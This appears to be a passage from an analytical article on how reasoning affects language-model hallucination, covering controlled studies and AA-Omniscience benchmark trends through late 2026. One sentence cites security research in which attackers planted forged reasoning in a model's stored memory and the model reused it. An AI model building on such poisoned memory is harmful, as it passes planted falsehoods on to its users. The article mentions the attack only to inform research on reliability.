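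Among comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off, *HalluWorld* (2026) gives the clearest evidence against reasoning. It tests models against a reference description of a world. Extended thinking lowered error rates on what the model could read directly from the context, from 2.8% to 1.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. But on causal questions, where the model has to simulate what would happen next, it raised error rates from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. *HalluWorld* suggests that a longer simulation gives the model more chances to make up plausible intermediate states.

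This comparison used the same model on both sides, so the harm does come from reasoning. The finding is narrow, though. A long simulation and the recall of a birthday are unlikely to go wrong in the same way, and PhantomBench found that one model invented fewer meanings for nonexistent terms when it reasoned more.

### Longer reasoning

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues left reasoning on and varied its length. They tested 12 models at first and 14 in the ICLR 2026 version of the paper. For some models, they changed an effort setting or a token budget. For others, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning. Most prompts included an instruction to answer only if sure.

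Accuracy rarely improved much. On both sets of questions, o4-mini wrote ten times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 mini gained 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, then nothing more at high effort, although its reasoning tripled in length. The overall error rate on SimpleQA moved more, and in both directions:

| Model | Change in reasoning | Change in overall error rate, points |
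|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Nearly ten times longer | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 300 to 3,300 tokens | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | Nearly ten times longer | +12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Larger token budget | +10 |
| Grok-3 mini | Low to high effort | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 530 to 1,580 tokens | more than −12 |

The other six of the original 12 models showed no consistent trend.

To find out why, Zhao and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered falsely at one reasoning length but not at the other. When gpt-oss-20b went from low to high effort, 95% of its new false answers were to questions it had previously declined. When Grok-3 mini did the same, 93.1% of the false answers that disappeared became abstentions rather than correct answers. Longer reasoning thus mainly changed how often the models tried to answer, with some trying more often and others less.

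The 95% figure is high partly because small models answer few SimpleQA questions correctly. They have few correct answers that could become wrong, so most of their new errors have to come from questions they had declined. But the pattern also holds on FRAMES, where models get more questions right. For each of the four models whose error rates rose on SimpleQA, more than 70% of the new false answers on FRAMES came from questions the model had previously declined.

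One question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AAAI, an AI society. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered a few years, noted its uncertainty and declined to answer. At high effort, it kept returning to 2005, imagined a CV and a list of fellows that confirmed the date, and wrongly answered 2005. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They found the pattern by reading examples, which show how longer reasoning can lead to a false answer but not how often this happens.

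Longer reasoning does help when a question needs several steps and the model would otherwise run out of tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 tokens, it worked out only her new birth year before answering Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it finished the calculation and correctly answered Harold Wilson. On FRAMES, 71.5% of the false answers that this model avoided with the larger budget became correct answers.

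The prompt can matter more than any of this. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B gave false answers to over 90% of SimpleQA questions, but to 30% when it was told to answer only if sure. If a study changed both the prompt and the reasoning setting, the prompt's effect could easily be mistaken for an effect of reasoning.

### How reasoning helps a model remember

It isn't obvious why thinking should help at all with a question like Mylopoulos's fellowship, which has no steps to work through. Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on how much it can. Let $A$ be the correct answer, $\hat{p}$ the trained model and $\hat{R}$ its final response to a question $c$. Then

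$$I(A;\hat{R}\mid c)\le I(A;\hat{p}\mid c),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, the response can't contain more information about the truth than the model already had. If there are $m$ equally likely answers, the chance of error is at least

$$1-\frac{I(A;\hat{p}\mid c)+\log 2}{\log m}.$$

For a stranger's birthday, with 365 possible answers and no information in the model, this gives at least 88%, however long the model thinks. (The true figure for a guess is 99.7%.)

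Within this limit, reasoning can still help a lot if a model has stored a fact but can't retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish such facts from those a model hasn't stored, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it in its original context, and as known if the model could answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet without thinking the leading models couldn't recall 25–33% of them. Across 13 models, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but didn't know directly.

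To study how reasoning affects recall, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested whether a model gave the right answer at least once in up to 100 attempts. They used questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 simpler ones from EntityQuestions. With reasoning on, three models reached right answers that they hardly ever reached without it.

The first experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With the model's own reasoning, it was 27.9% and 56.9%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra computation must help even when the words mean nothing. But filler longer than about 2,000 tokens made the results on SimpleQA Verified worse.

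Filler fell further short of real reasoning over many attempts, which suggests the content of the reasoning matters too. To test this, the researchers extracted the facts from each chain of thought, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with its reasoning switched off. These facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning and worked considerably better than meaningless text of similar length. For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal until it had a list of the other kings. Recalling related facts seems to make the right one easier to find.

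These two studies explain how reasoning can raise accuracy, but neither measures how often it leads to a false answer instead of an abstention. Calderon and colleagues leave abstentions out of their scores, and Gekhman and colleagues count only right answers. Their findings are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, in whose test Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more right answers and more wrong ones with reasoning.

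### When the chain of thought contains a false fact

If recalling true facts helps, recalling false ones might do harm. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check every fact in 100 chains of thought per question, then compared chains whose facts were all correct with chains that contained at least one false fact:

| Questions | Right answers, all facts correct | Right answers, at least one false fact |
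|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared chains of thought for the same question. The gap shrank but didn't disappear. They conclude that false facts in the reasoning make a wrong final answer more likely.

That conclusion may well be right, but this comparison shows only a correlation. The researchers sorted chains of thought that the model had already written; they didn't insert a false fact into one to see whether the answer changed. Comparing answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation, but not differences between attempts. If the model confuses two people with similar names at the start of one attempt, it will probably get both the intermediate facts and the answer wrong, and correcting one of those facts might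 not change the answer.

The length of the reasoning chain is another possible explanation. If each fact has a 5% chance of being false, a chain with 5 facts has a 23% chance of containing an error and a chain with 20 facts has a 64% chance. A model may also write longer chains on questions that are hard for it, so long chains would have more false facts and worse answers even if the false facts did not cause the wrong answers.

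In the experiment on true facts, the researchers supplied the facts themselves and compared the result with the result from filler, so they could attribute the improvement to the facts. The same design would work for false facts. Researchers could take a chain of thought with no errors, change one fact, and let the model finish. Yu and colleagues cite similar security research in which attackers planted forged reasoning in a model's stored memory and the model reused it. This shows that a model can build on false reasoning, but not how often it builds on its own mistakes.

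Even if every false fact did some harm, reasoning could still help overall. On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 26.4% of the time after a chain of thought with a false fact, and 20.6% of the time without reasoning. On EntityQuestions, it was right 32.2% of the time after such a chain and 45.7% of the time without reasoning. Neither comparison is exact, because the chains with false facts cover a different mix of questions.

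### The matched test that no study has passed

Yu and colleagues set out what a study would need to show to establish that better reasoning comes at the expense of factual reliability. It has to make one specified change, such as turning reasoning on or adding a stage of training. If $\Delta R$ is the resulting change in reasoning ability and $\Delta F$ the change in factual reliability, the study has to find that

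$$\Delta R>\delta_R \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta F<-\delta_F,$$

where $\delta_R$ and $\delta_F$ are the smallest differences worth caring about, chosen in advance. If both margins are 2 points, a change that raised a mathematics score by 15 points and lowered a factual score by 5 would qualify, provided that the result was statistically secure.

To test whether reasoning itself causes the difference, a study must keep everything else the same. If it varies how a model answers, it must use the same trained model with otherwise identical settings. If it varies training, it must start from the same base model and keep the rest of the training the same. Both versions must answer the same questions and have the same judge. The study must also measure reasoning ability directly, since a long chain of thought or the label "reasoning model" doesn't prove that a model reasons well.

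Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources against this standard, 34 from their survey and 24 from further searches. None met it, even when they dropped the requirements for margins and statistical certainty. Studies fell short for different reasons:

| Study | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Data, rewards and training methods all changed together |
| Chen and colleagues, on R1 and QwQ | The models differed, and so did the detail in their answers |
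| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy rose overall, and prompts and sampling differed between modes |
| Zhao and colleagues | They measured the length of reasoning, not reasoning ability |
| Gekhman and colleagues | They observed false facts but didn't introduce them |

Most of these 58 studies were not designed to look for harm, and a study can fail the criterion just because it didn't include a mathematics test alongside the factual one. Yu and colleagues say explicitly that failing the criterion leaves the trade-off unresolved and doesn't establish that there is no harm.

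The criterion is also stricter than the original argument requires. It requires a trade-off, in which a model reasons better but becomes less reliable, while the third premise requires only that reasoning make the model less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rise from 29.1% to 48.1% false answers and the Claude models' worse results on causal questions are both evidence for the premise, even though neither study shows a separate gain in reasoning ability. But GPT-5 and the Qwen models are equally good evidence against it. The third premise has little support as a claim about reasoning models in general, but it is probably true of some models on some tasks.

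The effect of training remains the most uncertain, because comparisons with reasoning switched on and off can't detect it, and comparisons between different models change too much at once. Yu and colleagues propose training several copies of one base model with different rewards, keeping the data, the amount of training and the tests the same, and repeating each run to rule out chance. One copy might get credit only for right answers, while another might also lose points for wrong ones. Testing every copy on mathematics and on factual questions, with abstentions counted separately, would show whether learning to reason makes a model less reliable or whether that depends on what the reward leaves out.

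## Whether hallucination is rising or falling from 2024 to 2026

Nearly all leading models now reason before they answer, so the argument has shifted to whether new models hallucinate more than old ones. The tests disagree about this too, even for one company's models. The table shows three OpenAI models on three tests, with GPT-5 in its reasoning mode:

| Test | GPT-4o (2024) | o3 (April 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
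|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, wrong answers out of all questions | 61% | 51% | 44% |
| Biographies from memory, claims with errors | 5.6% | 24.2% | 3.7% |
| Vectara's short articles, hallucinated summaries | 1.5% | 6.8% | 1.4% |

From GPT-4o to o3, the error rate fell on SimpleQA and more than quadrupled on the other two tests. GPT-5 then did at least as well as GPT-4o on all three. The trend also depends on which 2024 model is the starting point. OpenAI's o1 answered 44% of SimpleQA's questions wrong, and the error rate on that test then rose with o3 and returned to o1's level with GPT-5.

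### The best scores on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience has the most continuous record since then. Its index deducts one point for each wrong answer, and its published "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, including abstentions.

The highest index score at launch in November 2025 was 4.8. Days later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33 on Jackson and colleagues' results page in April 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 40 in June, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and GPT-6 Astra led in September with 44.

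The index $I$ and the non-correct error rate $h$ together determine the accuracy $A$. Written as fractions,

$$I = A - h(1-A), \qquad\text{so}\qquad A=\frac{I+h}{1+h}.$$

For Gemini 3.1 Pro this gives $(0.33+0.50)/1.50$, or about 55%. The accuracy figures marked "about" come from this formula:

| Leader on the index | Date | Index | Accuracy | Non-correct error rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
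| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025, at launch | 4.8 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 13 | about 54% | 88% | about 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 33 | about 55% | 50% | about 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 40 | about 61% | 55% | about 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 44 | about 63% | 51% | about 19% |

The last row is less exact than the others because Astra's index is for its "high" reasoning setting, while its non-correct error rate is for its "max" setting.

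The leading model at launch gave 36 right answers and 31 wrong ones per 100 questions, and the leader ten months later gave about 63 right and 19 wrong. The leader's published hallucination rate went from 48% to 51% over the same period, so anyone who followed only that rate might have concluded that nothing had improved.

The change between those two points was uneven. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 10 more wrong answers per 100 questions than Claude 4.1 Opus, but it took the lead because it also gave about 18 more right ones. If each wrong answer had subtracted two points instead of one, Claude would have stayed ahead.

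Gemini 3.1 Pro improved differently. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, its non-correct error rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Its accuracy was about the same, so nearly all of its 20-point gain on the index came from giving fewer false answers to questions it couldn't get right. The next gain came from knowledge again. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* attributes Fable 5's lead mainly to higher accuracy and describes its 55% hallucination rate as middling.

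### How GPT-5.5's hallucination rate rose while its false answers fell

The two measures can also move in opposite directions for successive models from one company. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a non-correct error rate of 81% at launch. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives an accuracy of 57% and a rate of 86%. The other rows follow from these figures:

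| | GPT-5 (high) | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39% | 57% | GPT-5.5 |
| Overall error rate | 49% | 37% | GPT-5.5 |
| Declined or partly correct | 12% | 6% | |
| Attempted error rate, ignoring partly correct answers | 56% | 39% | GPT-5.5 |
| Non-correct error rate | 81% | 86% | GPT-5 |
| Index | −10 | 20 | GPT-5.5 |

GPT-5.5 gave 12 fewer false answers per 100 questions than GPT-5, yet its published hallucination rate was 5 points higher. The rate excludes questions the model answers correctly and therefore covers 61% of the questions for GPT-5 and 43% for GPT-5.5. As a model learns more, the denominator shrinks to the questions it finds hardest, so the two models' rates describe different sets of questions.

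Whether a smaller denominator raises the rate depends on which failures disappear. GPT-5.5 had 18 fewer failures per 100 questions than GPT-5, with about 12 fewer false answers and 6 fewer abstentions or partly correct answers. False answers made up 81% of GPT-5's failures but only 69% of the reduction, so their share of the remaining failures rose. If GPT-5.5 had abstained instead of giving a false answer on two more questions per 100, its rate would have been no higher than GPT-5's.

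The 86% is still useful when the model probably doesn't know the answer, such as when a lawyer asks about an obscure local ruling, because it measures how often GPT-5.5 makes something up in that situation. The overall error rate is better for estimating how many false answers a person will get across a range of questions like the benchmark's.

Part of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 may come from how they were tested. The reasoning settings weren't the same, although GPT-5.5's accuracy was only a point lower at "high". Artificial Analysis also replaced the judge when Google withdrew the original. These changes could plausibly explain the 5-point rise in the rate, but probably not the 12-point fall in false answers.

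A rise in the rate can also accompany a real increase in false answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5 with its successor, Fable 5.1:

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Non-correct error rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Overall error rate, calculated | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| Index, calculated | 43.4 | 43.4 |

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gave about two more right answers per 100 questions and about two more wrong ones, which cancel out exactly in the index. Its hallucination rate rose by 9 points, nearly twice the increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The number of false answers rose by less than a tenth for Anthropic and fell by a quarter for OpenAI, although a newspaper could have reported both rate increases as "hallucinations are getting worse".

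### A measure with no steady direction

The model with the lowest non-correct error rate has changed several times, and so has the type of model. In April 2026 it was a reasoning model, Grok 4.20, at 17%. By September it was MiniCPM5-1B, the tiny non-reasoning model that scored 1% by declining nearly every question. At the start of November it was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a reasoning model, at 4%. Judging by the top place alone would therefore have favored reasoning models in April and November but not in September.

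Developers have also moved in different directions. These are non-correct error rates from the original version of the test:

| Developer | Successive models |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro 88% → Gemini 3.1 Pro 50% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 81% → GPT-5.5 86% → GPT-5.6 Sol 92% → GPT-6 Astra 51% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 36% → Claude Opus 5 50% |
| xAI | Grok 4 64% → Grok 4.20 17% |

OpenAI's hallucination rate rose for about a year, then nearly halved with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra was also 4 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol. The overall error rate is $h(1-A)$, where $h$ is the hallucination rate and $A$ is accuracy. Both factors fell, so Astra must have given at least 45% fewer false answers than Sol, whatever their exact accuracies.

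Anthropic's hallucination rate rose because its models became more willing to answer. Opus 4.7's scores imply that it attempted about 65% of the questions, whereas Opus 5 attempted 88%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* also attributes the higher rate to Opus 5's tendency to answer even when uncertain.

All these companies were making their models better at reasoning, so improvements in reasoning can't explain why the hallucination rates moved in different directions. The rates probably diverged because developers can change how often a model declines to answer without changing much else. Accuracy barely changed from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, or from Sol to Astra, while the hallucination rate fell by about 40 points each time. The same pattern had appeared in 2025 in the SimpleQA results for OpenAI's two small models.

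### When the test changes instead of the models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that models now reach near-top scores within months on tests meant to stay difficult for years. Testers then have to replace the questions, so new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. For example, Vectara changed the articles in its test in late 2025. A chart joining the old and new results would show GPT-5 getting sharply worse, although the model hadn't changed.

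Changing the judge can have a similar effect. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced AA-Omniscience's judge with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, chosen for its strong agreement with human graders. Claude Fable 5's published hallucination rate rose from 55% in June to 63.6% in September, and its accuracy rose from about 61% to 65.4%.

The new judge is the most likely cause. Suppose it marked as correct about 4 answers per 100 that the old judge had marked partly correct. The same 21 false answers would then be divided by 35 failures instead of 39, and the rate would rise to about 62% with no additional false answers. As before, the rate rises because the denominator shrinks, but here that can happen even if the model has learned nothing.

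Artificial Analysis described the new judges' effect on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, as small, with most models moving by less than a point. At the time, AA-Omniscience's accuracy made up 8% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate made up 4%. Fable 5's higher accuracy would have added about 0.3 points and its higher hallucination rate would have removed about 0.3, so the index could stay the same while both parts changed considerably.

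Fable 5's scores also partly reflect answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's system can send it questions that the safety filters flag. In June this happened in about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index, mostly scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. If Fable 5 had kept a flagged question, it might have refused to answer, which the index would treat as an abstention.

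### Version 1.1 and Gemini 4

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the questions too. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published, which developers could have used in training. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. It warns that scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

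Removing easy questions affects the measures differently. Take a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong and declines 15, and then remove 30 questions that it got right:

| | All 100 questions | Without the 30 easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 43% |
| Overall error rate | 25% | 36% |
| Index | 35 | 7 |
| Non-correct error rate | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The model gives the same answers to the remaining questions, but its index falls by 28 points and its overall error rate rises by 11. The non-correct error rate doesn't change, because it never included the questions that the model got right. This is an advantage of that measure, although adding new questions or correcting old ones can still change it.

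Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that most models score lower on the new version because of the dataset, not because they have become worse. Claude Fable 5.1 instead rose from 43 on the original version in September to 46 on the new one, perhaps because some of the questions it had "failed" were faulty.

The new version also includes unpublished questions to help detect memorisation. Across 86 models, scores on the published and unpublished questions differed by only 0.2 points on average at launch. A wider gap in later models would suggest that developers have trained them on the published questions.

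Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led version 1.1 at the start of November 2026 with 54 points. That is 10 points more than GPT-6 Astra scored on the old version two months earlier, but the two versions use different questions. Fable 5.1 allows a fairer comparison because it was tested on both. Its gap to the leader grew from one point on the old version to eight on the new one. Google has therefore made a large advance, though a single model is a weak basis for comparing two sets of questions.

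Carbon's improvement over Google's previous models comes largely from declining to answer. The table shows how it differs from Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy. All figures except the index, Fable's accuracy and Carbon's non-correct error rate are calculated:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 54 | 46 |
| Accuracy | about 59% | 68% |
| Overall error rate | about 5% | 22% |
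| Declined or partly correct | about 37% | 10% |
| Non-correct error rate | 11% | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, the two would tie when a wrong answer loses about 0.54 points. Fable is therefore the better choice only for someone willing to accept answers that have about a one-in-three chance of being right.

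Gemini 4 Argon, released a month before Carbon, has an even lower non-correct error rate, at 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains on the Intelligence Index partly to fewer hallucinations. But the model isn't among the top three on AA-Omniscience's main score, so it can have answered at most about 49% of the questions fully correctly. It gave false answers to only 2 to 4%. Google was offering both models only to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested them, so these low error rates didn't yet describe what most Gemini users would encounter.

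The Intelligence Index doesn't use AA-Omniscience's main score. Since September, it has given accuracy a weight of 10% and 100% minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Under this weighting, a model can score lower after learning more and making no new mistakes. Suppose Fable 5.1 correctly answered one more question in every hundred, one it had previously declined. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, adding 0.10 points. But its 22 false answers would be divided by 31 failures instead of 32, raising its hallucination rate from about 69% to 71% and removing 0.11 points. On these rounded figures, its overall score would fall by about 0.01 points.
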